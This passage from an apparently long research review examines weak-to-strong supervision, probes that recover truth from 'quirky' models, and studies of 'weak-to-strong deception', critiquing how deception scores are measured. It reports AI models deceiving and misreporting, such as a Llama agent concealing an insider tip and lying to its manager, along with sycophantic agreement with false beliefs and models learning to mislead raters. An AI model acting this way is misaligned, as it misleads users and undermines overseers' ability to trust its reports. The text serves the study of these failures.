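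Civil Comments is a dataset of comments from news sites, labelled for properties such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Canavan and colleagues note in a post about the study that the PCA ensembles that had worked on LIAR did not help here.

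They conclude that political leaning and toxicity are more salient to the model than factual correctness and sexual explicitness. They infer this from the same results it is meant to explain, and the LIAR results have another possible explanation. The wording of a political statement often reveals its leaning, while checking the statement may require facts that a model with 8 billion parameters doesn't have. The methods might then follow political leaning because the model has little other information to use.

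Competing features also affected two tests that Canavan and colleagues designed for other purposes. In one, models had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Most methods did poorly even when the data contained equal numbers of each, partly because of salient features such as answer length. The other test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. Some methods learned to separate maths from politics, and bootstrapped prompting marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

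None of these methods uses weak labels on the target task, and Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training or any other kind of fine-tuning. Their results therefore show what a student leans towards before weak supervision, but not how weak labels change that.

The bit-counting example suggests when the student's initial preference would matter. Suppose a supervisor labels 70% of political statements correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to politics. Its labels match the truth 70% of the time and political leaning 50% of the time. Encoding the labels takes 0.88 bits each if the student explains them as the truth plus noise, compared with 1 bit if it explains them by political leaning. Even if the student starts with a 50-bit preference for political leaning, about 420 labels are enough to make the truth the better explanation. But if the supervisor also tends to mark left-wing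 statements as true, its labels may fit political leaning as well as they fit the truth, and adding more labels will not correct the student.

### Three possible outcomes

Suppose now that training has finished and the supervisor's labels contained an error rule. The student could end up in one of three states:

- It outputs the intended rule.
- It outputs the error rule but still represents the truth.
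- It represents only the error rule.

Tests of the student's answers can show whether they follow the intended rule. But if the answers follow the error rule, they don't show whether the student still represents the truth. This matters because researchers may be able to read the truth from the activations of a student that still represents it. In the earlier example of code reviewers who overlook one type of security hole, a student might label the code safe while a probe on its activations detects the hole. If the student no longer represents the hole, no probe can find it.

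### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that answer according to an error rule on some prompts, then checked whether the models still represented the truth.

1. The researchers made 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. Each question had a correct answer, a second answer that followed an error rule, and a measure of its difficulty.
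2. They put the name Alice or Bob in every prompt. They fine-tuned a separate model on each dataset to give the correct answer when the name was Alice and the error rule's answer when it was Bob.
3. They trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the model's activations, using only prompts that contained "Alice".
4. They ran the probes on prompts that contained "Bob", where the model had learned to follow the error rule, and compared the probes' answers with the truth.

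They repeated this with eight pretrained models of up to 12 billion parameters, which gave 96 fine-tuned models. The error rules were meant to resemble mistakes that someone might make:

| Question | What Bob's answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Whether it is the region's largest city |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Whether its longitude is above zero, which means that it lies in the eastern hemisphere |
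| Is this answer to a science question correct? | Whether it appears in the accompanying passage |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never" |
| Is this the sum of two numbers? | Whether it is the true sum with the first digit increased by one |

Mallen and colleagues measured success with AUC, the ranking score from the medical-image study, and adapted PGR to probes by replacing accuracy with AUC. The floor was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from Bob's prompts, and the ceiling was a probe trained to predict the correct answers from Alice's prompts. A probe that scores 0 therefore tracks the truth no better than Bob's answers do.

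| Training data for the probe | Test data | Share of the AUC gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's questions | Bob's questions | 89% |
| Alice's easiest quarter of questions | Bob's hardest quarter | 75% |
| Bob's questions, with the correct answers | Bob's hardest quarter | 98% |

The first two figures are for the best type of probe, a logistic regression trained on pairs of opposite statements like those in CCS. On hard questions, its AUC was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The last figure is for a probe that used information nobody would have in practice. It shows that the activations on Bob's prompts contained almost as much about the truth as those on Alice's, so the remaining gap was mainly due to the first probe's limited training data.

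A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a probe's results depend on which layer it reads. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth on Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's wrong output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as it did at the best layer, a method that requires no labels for Bob's questions.

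To follow Bob's addition rule, a model needs some representation of the true sum so that it can increase the first digit, but it can judge a city by its longitude without considering its latitude. This difference matters because a result that held only for rules that need the truth would be little evidence about most errors. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap on hard questions about hemispheres and 86% on those about implication, compared with 81% for addition, so the models kept the truth accessible even when Bob's rule didn't use it.

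Recovery was also higher for more capable models, and slightly lower after full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, than after a small, restricted change to them. On hard questions, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap after full fine-tuning and 76% after the restricted change. This comparison left out the largest model, but it suggests that heavier training might make the truth harder for probes to recover.

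Methods without labels were much less reliable here, as the work on salience would predict. CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when trained on all of Alice's and Bob's questions. With the same change, a similar method based on PCA fell from 54% to 36%.

### Why the name makes the task easier

The name in the prompt makes Bob's rule unusually easy to learn. Wrong answers to Bob's questions do not contradict correct answers to Alice's, so the model can fit all its labels by keeping both rules and using the name to choose between them. Ordinary weak labels have no such marker, so the student has to work out from the question itself when the supervisor will be wrong. The name also resembles the weak label that Burns and colleagues wrote into the prompt, but it indicates which rule to follow rather than giving the answer.

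The design also protects the model's knowledge of the correct answers, because training still rewards those answers on prompts that mention Alice. In weak-to-strong training, however, every label comes from the weak supervisor. If the supervisor is consistently wrong about one type of question, no label rewards the student for remembering the right answers to those questions.

Even with the name as a cue, models did not always learn the error rule. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on modified versions of the datasets. The models often learned to answer correctly before they learned to answer differently for Bob, and Burns and colleagues' students often learned in a similar order. On some datasets, performance on held-out questions got substantially worse before the models learned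 to treat the two names differently. Llama failed to learn the difference on three datasets and Mistral on two.

Johnston and colleagues mainly wanted to use the activations for a different purpose, to flag answers that should not be trusted. Mallen and colleagues had fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions and used it to measure how unusual the activations were on new questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. But the detector was fitted only to questions with the name Alice, so it could have done well just by detecting an unfamiliar name.

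To test this, Johnston and colleagues replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names for each role. They trained the detector on four of the names that went with correct answers and tested it on 12 other names for each role. On Mistral, detection improved only on modular addition and was much worse on many other datasets. None of the detectors they tried worked for every model and task.

This weakness does not affect Mallen and colleagues' main result. Every prompt in that test contained "Bob", so recognising the name could not help a probe decide which statements were true. The result does depend on the training, in which the name indicated when to use each rule. Johnston and colleagues' version kept this feature, since each name still belonged to one role.

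### Which outcomes the evidence covers

In the ordinary weak-to-strong experiments, the student's answers follow the intended rule in many cases. For example, the student models in Goel and colleagues' experiments usually gave the right answer when only their supervisor was wrong.

Mallen and colleagues showed that a model can give answers that follow an error rule and still represent the truth. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment on BTLM, a transformer like most language models, and on Mamba, a recurrent network. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions reached an average AUC of up to 0.75 on Bob's hard questions for BTLM and 0.78 for Mamba, so the result holds for more than one type of model. In all these experiments, however, the models were trained to give true answers on half of the task, and a name marked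 the other half.

Showing that a student represents only the error rule is much harder, because a probe can fail for other reasons. For example, in Paulo and colleagues' results on square numbers, Mamba could tell correct squares from incorrect ones on Alice's hard questions with an AUC of 0.77, but every probe had an AUC of about 0.5 on Bob's. The model may not have represented the correct answer when Bob's name appeared. But the probes were trained on small numbers and may not have generalised to large ones, or the answer may have been in a layer that the researchers did not choose. A probe trained on correct answers to Bob's own questions, like the one that recovered 98% of the gap for Mallen and colleagues, would help to separate these explanations.

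A successful probe shows that information about the truth is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Mallen and colleagues found that even probes with random weights could sometimes tell true statements from false ones reasonably well, once the researchers had used labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true". They also changed the activations along the directions that the probes had found. This affected the model's answers far more for directions based on the difference between the average activations for true and false statements than for those found by logistic regression, the method behind their best result.

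Mallen and colleagues also doubt that a model keeps every character's beliefs available in every context. Their fine-tuning covered one narrow task with two characters, whose knowledge had little else to compete with for space. They add that their experiments do not cover a model that, like the human simulator, never tracks the truth but matches it wherever people can check.

The students in the weak-to-strong experiments fall between these cases. Burns and colleagues' language models had some access to the truth before they learned their supervisors' mistakes, while the medical-image students may never have represented tumours well enough to have such knowledge to lose. Testing this would require probes on students whose training labels all came from a weak supervisor, with nothing in the prompt to mark the wrong ones. Mallen and colleagues recommend a similar experiment using human preference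 labels, in which researchers would find cases where the model's output repeats a labelling error and check whether its activations still show the right answer.

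## Weak-to-strong deception: the experiments and what they show

A student sometimes gets questions wrong that it could have answered correctly. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (June 2024, revised February 2025), Yang, Shen and colleagues tested whether these mistakes are concentrated where the supervisor cannot notice them. They use the term weak-to-strong deception for a student that behaves as intended on questions its supervisor understands but misbehaves on questions that only the student understands.

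Yang and colleagues looked for this pattern where two training goals compete. Developers usually want a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless, but earlier studies had found that training for one goal can make a model worse at the other. Yang and colleagues call this loss the conflict tax. They wanted to know which items a student gives up if it has to lose some harmlessness to become more helpful.

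### Four areas of knowledge

Each item in these experiments is a user's prompt with two replies, one more harmless than the other. A model's confidence on an item is the probability it gives to the more harmless reply being better, so it answers correctly if its confidence is at least 0.5. Yang and colleagues count an item as known to a model if the model's confidence is at least 0.75 after training on correct labels. For the student, they use the ceiling model's confidence.

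An item therefore counts as "unknown" both to a supervisor with a confidence of 0.6, which is right but unsure, and to one with a confidence of 0.1, which strongly prefers the harmful reply.

Sorting items by what each model knows gives four areas. Yang and colleagues argue that a student that has to give something up should do so in this order:

| | Supervisor knows | Supervisor does not know |
|---|---|---|
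| Student does not know | Second | First |
| Student knows | Third | Last |

The items that only the student knows come last because they are the main benefit of weak-to-strong training and because the supervisor cannot see what goes wrong on them.

To measure how far a student departs from this order, Yang and colleagues train it twice, once on the supervisor's labels alone and once with a conflicting goal added. An item is newly wrong if the first student gets it right and the second gets it wrong. Then:

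deception score = newly wrong items that only the student knows / all newly wrong items

If the conflict makes 400 of 4,000 test items newly wrong, and 120 of those 400 are known to the student and unknown to the supervisor, the score is 120/400 = 0.30.

### The experiments

The supervisor's task was to teach the student to prefer harmless replies. Yang and colleagues drew 12,000 items from CAI-Harmless, a dataset of paired replies, and split them into three equal parts. They trained the supervisor and the ceiling model on the first part, with correct labels. The supervisor labelled the second part for the student, and the third part was the test set.

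They created the conflict in two ways:

- **Explicit conflict.** Whenever the student preferred the harmful reply during training, an extra term in the loss rewarded it for moving further in that direction. This stands for a second supervisor who wants harmful replies.
- **Implicit conflict.** The student also trained on 4,000 pairs of replies with correct labels for helpfulness. This is closer to what developers do.

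The first set of experiments used reward models from the GPT-2 family (four sizes) and the OPT family (2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters) as supervisors and students. The student learned from the supervisor's probabilities, as in the work of Burns and colleagues.

In the second set, the students were language models that learned directly from preferences through two training methods, SimPO and DPO. Both methods raise the probability that a model gives to the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The student now saw only which reply the supervisor preferred, without a probability. Yang and colleagues added Mistral-7B to the students and ran further SimPO tests on Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

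For SimPO, a model's confidence depends on the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of each reply. At a confidence of 0.75, the model gives the tokens of the harmless reply about three times the probability, on average, that it gives those of the harmful one, which makes this a demanding definition of what the model knows.

### The scores

Nearly all the deception scores for reward models were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5, especially when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. Scores were higher for more capable students trained by the same supervisor, and lower when the same student had a more capable supervisor.

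The pattern was the same under SimPO and DPO. Yang and colleagues had suspected that the supervisor's probabilities revealed to the student what the supervisor did not know. Since the scores remained positive when the student saw only preferences, they concluded that a student may be able to infer this roughly from which preferences are right and wrong.

The main conclusions also held at confidence thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85. Halving the weight of the explicit conflict lowered the scores. The Llama models gave similar results, including in a comparison of two 8-billion-parameter models that differed in capability, so size alone does not explain the scores. In a small test with 400 items in each part, Yang and colleagues replaced harmlessness with honesty, defined as refusing unanswerable questions, and again found positive scores.

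Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between neighbouring models may be due to chance. In the preference experiments with SimPO, students of the two smallest GPT-2 supervisors were less accurate than their supervisors, and students of the larger ones did not always do better. The scores in those settings therefore measure how much worse a training method became when it was already working poorly.

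### Comparing the score with the size of the area

Yang and colleagues regard any positive score as a sign of deception, because they think the conflict should never cost the student items that only it knows. But a student that lost items completely at random would also have a positive score. The following invented numbers break down the earlier example, in which the score was 0.30:

| Area | Right without the conflict | Newly wrong with the conflict | Failure rate | Share of newly wrong items |
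|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows | 600 | 200 | 33% | 50% |
| Only the supervisor knows | 400 | 40 | 10% | 10% |
| Both know | 1,100 | 40 | 4% | 10% |
| Only the student knows | 900 | 120 | 13% | 30% |
| All items | 3,000 | 400 | 13% | 100% |

The student fails on 13% of the items that only it knows, which is the same as its overall failure rate. The score is 0.30 because these items make up 30% of those the student could fail on. The student still departs from the order that Yang and colleagues want, since it fails on these items more often than on those both models know. But it fails most often on items neither model knows, as ordinary ignorance would predict.

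Because the score is a share, it also doesn't measure how much harm the conflict did. A second student with only 100 newly wrong items, 50 of them in the area that only it knows, would score 0.50, even though it had fewer newly wrong items in that area than the first student did.

A more capable student has a larger area of knowledge that its supervisor lacks, so more of its newly wrong items would fall there by chance. To check for this, Yang and colleagues used the largest GPT-2 as supervisor and compared the rise in the deception score with the rise in the area's share of all test items. The score grew faster, especially under explicit conflict. They concluded that the larger area explains only a limited part of the rise, and that stronger students are probably more prone to deceive.

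This conclusion assumes that, without any tendency to deceive, the newly wrong items would be spread evenly over the test items. But there are reasons to expect them to cluster where the supervisor is unsure, even if the student has no representation of what the supervisor knows.

### What the explicit-conflict loss rewards

One reason is the loss function Yang and colleagues used for explicit conflict between reward models. The calculation below is not in their paper.

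Let s be the student's confidence on a training item and w the supervisor's confidence on it, which serves as the weak label. The loss is:

loss = CE(s, w) + 0.5 · CE(s, 0), where the second term applies only if s is below 0.5

CE is cross-entropy, as in the confidence loss. If s is above 0.5, only the first term applies and the loss is lowest at s = w. If s is below 0.5, the loss is:

−w · ln s − (1.5 − w) · ln(1 − s)

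Its derivative is zero when w/s = (1.5 − w)/(1 − s), which gives s = w/1.5. A student whose confidence is below 0.5 moves towards w/1.5. If the weak label is 0.75 or higher, w/1.5 is at least 0.5, so the student's confidence rises to the boundary and then continues to the correct answer. If the weak label is below 0.75, the student settles below 0.5 and stays wrong.

| Weak label | Where a student that starts above 0.5 settles | Where a student that starts below 0.5 settles |
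|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

When the weak label is 0.6, which is correct but low-confidence, a student trained without the conflict settles at 0.6 and is right wherever it started. With the conflict, a student that starts at 0.45 falls to 0.40, and one that starts at 0.30 rises only to 0.40, so both end up wrong. When the weak label is 0.4, the student settles on the wrong answer with or without the conflict, so the conflict adds no new error.

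The loss can therefore trap a student in this way only when the weak label is between 0.5 and 0.75. Yang and colleagues also used 0.75 as the threshold below which an item counts as unknown to the supervisor, so every item in this range counts as unknown. The upper limit of the range matches that threshold because they chose a conflict weight of 0.5. For a weight α, the upper limit is (1 + α)/2.

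The tests with other confidence thresholds do not rule out this explanation, because the whole trap still lies in the unknown area at thresholds of 0.80 and 0.85, and most of it does at 0.70.

A student could therefore fail where its supervisor is unsure simply by following the loss, without needing to know that it has a supervisor. This explanation depends on many items starting below 0.5, which is likely if an untrained scoring layer gives predictions scattered closely around 0.5. It also depends on the student failing on new items that resemble those with unsure labels, because Yang and colleagues measured the score on items that the student had not trained on. Matching the supervisor's probabilities already teaches a student to recognise such items.

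The same reasoning affects the comparison with the size of the area. Suppose the supervisor does not know 2,400 of the 4,000 test items, and the newly wrong items are a random selection from these 2,400:

| Student | Items that only the student knows | Share of all 4,000 items | Expected deception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 800 | 20% | 800/2,400 = 0.33 |
| Larger | 1,600 | 40% | 1,600/2,400 = 0.67 |

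The score rises by 33 percentage points while the area's share rises by only 20, although neither student favours the items that only it knows. A score that rises faster than the area's share is therefore weak evidence that stronger students are more prone to deceive. The evidence would be better if the score also rose faster than the area's share of the items the supervisor does not know.

### Where the calculation does not apply

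The calculation does not cover implicit conflict, because that setting has no term that applies only when the student is wrong. It also does not cover SimPO and DPO, where the supervisor's label is a plain preference and cannot take a value such as 0.6. Yang and colleagues found positive scores in all these settings, so the trap cannot be the whole explanation.

A looser argument applies to explicit conflict with plain preferences. If the supervisor's preference is right and the student is wrong, the push towards the right answer is always stronger than the extra push away from it, which has half the weight. If the supervisor's preference is wrong, both pushes are towards the wrong answer. The extra term therefore causes most of its harm on items that the supervisor got wrong, all of which count as unknown to the supervisor.

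For implicit conflict, the most likely simple explanation is that some items are easier to tip over than others. Yang and colleagues describe one example in detail, in which a user asks how to steal electricity and Mistral-7B is the student of the smallest GPT-2:

| Model | Confidence in the harmless reply |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.43 |
| Ceiling model | 0.99 |
| Student without the conflict | 0.53 |
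| Student with implicit conflict | 0.30 |

This item counts towards the deception score because the ceiling model answers it correctly and the supervisor does not. But the student was only barely right before the conflict, so even a small change in its weights could have made it wrong. A student trained by a supervisor that is wrong or has low confidence on some items will often have low confidence on them too, even if it could have learned them well from correct labels. The student would then get those items wrong first when trained on a second goal.

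Researchers could check this by comparing items on which the student without the conflict was equally confident. Suppose its confidence was 0.53 on two groups of items, one known to the supervisor and one unknown. A student that exploits its supervisor's ignorance should lose more answers in the unknown group, while a student that only loses its least confident answers should lose them at about the same rate in both groups.

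### Filtering, reweighting and an intermediate model

If the student uses its supervisor's mistakes to work out what the supervisor does not know, removing those mistakes should reduce deception. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the SimPO experiments with implicit conflict, keeping only the training items on which the supervisor's confidence in the correct answer was at least 0.75. They cut the helpfulness data to the same number of items. A developer could not filter the data this way without already having the correct answers.

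The deception scores did not fall reliably. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student may have inferred the supervisor's strengths and weaknesses from the kinds of items that remained. A simpler explanation is that the filter removed every harmlessness item the supervisor did not know, so the student had no training examples of how to treat such items while it learned to be helpful. Training on the filtered data resembles easy-to-hard generalization, in which the supervisor labels only the items it can handle.

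All the harmlessness labels in this test were correct, so the student cannot have learned an error rule from them. At least some of what the deception score measures must therefore come from something other than copying patterned mistakes.

Yang and colleagues also tried weighting each training item by |2w − 1|, where w is the supervisor's confidence. A confidence of 0.6 gives a weight of 0.2, and 0.95 gives 0.9. This weighting had little effect on reward models under implicit conflict. It reduces the influence of labels the supervisor is unsure of, but an item the supervisor gets confidently wrong, with w = 0.05, also has a weight of 0.9.

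The most effective remedy was adding a model of intermediate strength. The original supervisor labels data for the intermediate model, which then labels data for Mistral-7B, and the conflicting goal appears only in this last step. This made Mistral-7B more accurate and lowered its deception scores, though they remained well above zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate model knows some of the items that the original supervisor does not. The result fits both explanations, because better labels on those items would reduce the harm whether the student was exploiting its supervisor's ignorance or was merely unsure.

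### "Spontaneous" deception

Yang and colleagues also tested for deception without a conflicting goal. Among the items that the ceiling model got right and the weakly supervised student got wrong, they calculated the share that was within the student's knowledge but outside its supervisor's. They call this the absolute deception score. Most scores were well above zero, and they rose with the capability gap between student and supervisor, but they were lower than the scores with a conflicting goal.

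A stronger student knows more items, so more of the supervisor's wrong labels fall on items it knows. Yang and colleagues write that in this result they cannot fully separate that effect from a greater tendency to deceive, so they based their main analysis on conflicting goals.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a supervisor gets 1,000 test items wrong, and that two students each copy 30% of those mistakes on the items that their ceiling models get right:

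| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's mistakes that the ceiling model gets right | 600 | 800 |
| Of these, items that the ceiling model knows (confidence of at least 0.75) | 300 | 700 |
| Mistakes copied | 180 | 240 |
| Copied mistakes on items that the student knows | 90 | 210 |
| Absolute deception score | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Both students copy at the same rate, but the larger one scores much higher. Goel and colleagues counted the same kind of mistake among their students, but treated it as one model learning from another, which requires no intent to deceive.

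### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Among later studies of weak-to-strong deception, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the experiments, but it used a different measure. Its blind-spot deception score is the share of the student's mistakes on which the student's confidence in the right reply is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. The score requires neither a conflicting goal nor a ceiling model. Unlike Yang and colleagues' measure, it leaves out cases in which the supervisor is confidently wrong.

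Osooli and colleagues used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the supervisor and one with 8 billion as the student. They trained the supervisor either by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on replies that people preferred or by RLHF. They trained the student either by SFT on replies that the supervisor preferred or by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the supervisor's preferences replace human ones. They ran all four combinations on two datasets about safe replies, each with 5,000 test items. The error rates in the table are calculated from the numbers of mistakes they report.

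| Dataset | Supervisor's training | Student's training | Student's error rate | Blind-spot deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | SFT | 50% | 0.002 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | RLAIF | 50% | 0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF | SFT | 50% | 0.006 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF | RLAIF | 47% | 0.457 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | SFT | 50% | 0.023 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | RLAIF | 56% | 0.162 |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF | SFT | 50% | 0.040 |
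| HH-RLHF | RLHF | RLAIF | 54% | 0.073 |

The students chose the wrong reply about half the time, as they would by guessing. By this measure, they had hardly learned to prefer the safer reply, so their mistakes are weak evidence of whether a student fails on questions it knows how to answer. A score without a ceiling model takes less computation, but it cannot show that the student could have answered correctly.

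Osooli and colleagues' main finding is that blind-spot deception was highest where the student's confidence varied most, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight settings. Part of this relationship probably comes from how deception is measured, since a student whose confidence always stays near 0.5 cannot make a mistake with a confidence below 0.25. The highest score also needs checking. The paper lists a standard deviation of 0.117 for that student's confidence across the test items, but it also reports 898 mistakes with a confidence below 0.2, 462 of them below 0.1, which would imply a standard deviation of about 0.15 or more.

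The type of training that made the supervisor's blind spots most harmful differed between the two datasets. When the student trained with RLAIF, the score was higher with an RLHF supervisor on PKU-SafeRLHF and with an SFT supervisor on HH-RLHF. Osooli and colleagues used only one pair of models, so they did not test whether deception grows with the capability gap. They describe their score as a way to find risky areas "rather than a definitive proof of strategic intent".

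Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, treat the student's failures as overfitting to wrong labels and do not measure deception. Their work is relevant to the filtering test because they filtered without correct answers. They had the supervisor answer each maths question ten times, took its most common answer and kept the question if that answer came up often enough. With Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, this raised PGR on the GSM8K word problems from 7% to 99%, though the student's accuracy rose only from 75.2% to 80.3%.

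Stricter filtering helped at first and then made the student worse. On a harder set of problems, it lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale and cut the share of questions about counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. Shi and colleagues concluded that the student needs some of the hard questions the filter removes. This supports the simpler explanation of Yang and colleagues' filtering test, that the student goes wrong on items the supervisor does not know because the student has had no training on them.

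*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes using weak labels only for questions that the student does not already know how to answer, as judged by a classifier. Its limitations section cites weak-to-strong deception as a reason this classifier might not be reliable with future models.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) found the opposite trend using a different kind of supervision, peer prediction. This method scores a model's answer by how well it helps predict other models' answers, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. It resisted deception better as the capability gap between the weak judges and the strong model widened. This held for models instructed to deceive and for one that had become misleading through RLHF, although *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025) disputes the claim that such training teaches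 models to mislead people. Both trends could be real, because these experiments tested how well weak judges can detect a deceptive model, while Yang and colleagues studied what a student learns from weak labels.

### Deception as a false statement

Deceiving someone ordinarily means causing them to believe something false. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the student ranks pairs of replies, and the supervisor never sees the rankings or forms any belief about them. A positive deception score shows where the student makes mistakes, but does not show that it hides them.

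Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, define strategic deception as deliberately causing false beliefs to achieve something. They test for it directly by having a language model manage a simulated investment portfolio and giving it confidential information about a coming merger. They check whether the model trades on the information, hides this in its report to a manager, and keeps up the story when the manager asks. In one example, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters writes in its private reasoning that it needs to conceal the tip, then tells the manager that its analysis of market trends led to the trade, so the evidence includes both a false statement and a stated reason for making it.

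Onyame and colleagues also tried to reduce deception with weak supervision. They trained a small model on general examples of honest answers, none of which involved insider trading. They then trained a larger model from the same family, first on similar examples and then to match the small model's next-token probabilities on answers the larger model generated itself. For teams of three agents told to act ethically while the firm's survival was threatened, the share of runs with deception that persisted under questioning fell from 80% to 3%.

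Some of that drop came from the larger model's own training on honest examples, which alone cut persistent deception from 62% to 30% across all the tests with teams. All the tests used the same trading scenario, and another language model judged which answers were deceptive. The small model had learned from honest examples, so its labels did not contain a planted or known error rule about honesty. The experiment therefore shows that a weaker model can pass on a habit it has learned well, but does not cover a supervisor that mistakes some false statements for true ones.

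## Human raters who reward agreement and persuasion

When developers train a chatbot on human ratings, the raters are the weak supervisors. Raters sometimes prefer a wrong reply because it agrees with the user or is persuasive. A chatbot that learns to produce such replies has learned a supervisor-favouring error. When the error is telling users what they want to hear, researchers usually call it sycophancy.

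### From a slight preference to a habit

In RLHF, raters' preferences reach the chatbot through a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. Developers fit the scores to raters' choices between pairs of replies. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

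Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how this last stage can magnify a bias in the raters' choices. At the optimum, the chatbot's new probability of giving a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr). A larger β means that the developers optimise harder, with a weaker penalty for change.

Suppose that a user states a false belief and that raters choose a reply that agrees over one that corrects the user 56% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the agreeing reply a score that is ln(56/44), or about 0.24, higher. If the replies differ in no other way, the chatbot changes as follows:

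| Optimisation strength β | Chatbot that agreed 20% of the time | Chatbot that agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 46% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 74% | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but they follow Shapira and colleagues' formula. Raters' small preference for agreement can make a chatbot agree with false beliefs much more often, though it has much less effect on a chatbot that almost never does so to begin with. A slight preference for corrections would make agreement rarer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward rather than creating one. They also show that, under strong optimisation, sycophancy can rise even when corrections score higher on average, if a few agreeing replies have extremely high scores.

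### What raters preferred in 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

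Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a reply being preferred, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions to see what happens when agreeing with the user conflicts with telling the truth. For each one, they prepared a plain correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that agreed with the user as convincingly as possible. To get the sycophantic reply, they had a chatbot write 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

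The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the plain correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This figure probably overstates the model's bias towards sycophancy, because the plain correction gave no details and the sycophantic reply argued at length. The reward model usually scored corrections higher when they included an explanation, which is a fairer comparison, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. These were the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so part of that 45% may come from a lack of knowledge.

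Crowd workers also generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They could not look anything up and were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so their mistakes came from being persuaded. Users who rate replies about their own beliefs might do worse.

Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 replies from an earlier chatbot and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen replies agreed less often with users' wrong answers and repeated fewer of their mistakes. But Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and tailor its feedback to their tastes during reinforcement learning. It was already sycophantic when this stage began, so the researchers inferred that earlier training had also contributed.

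They also instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 of its replies to each misconception, and used a reward model to choose the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, an ideal reward model that always prefers a truthful reply still chose a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because the sample contained no truthful reply. Claude 2's reward model chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time, so it passed over a truthful reply for about two thirds of the misconceptions that had one.

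### Wrong answers that pass inspection

A model can also win approval by hiding the faults in its replies. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. They used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program to solve a problem, which counts as correct if it passes all the tests (34 on average).

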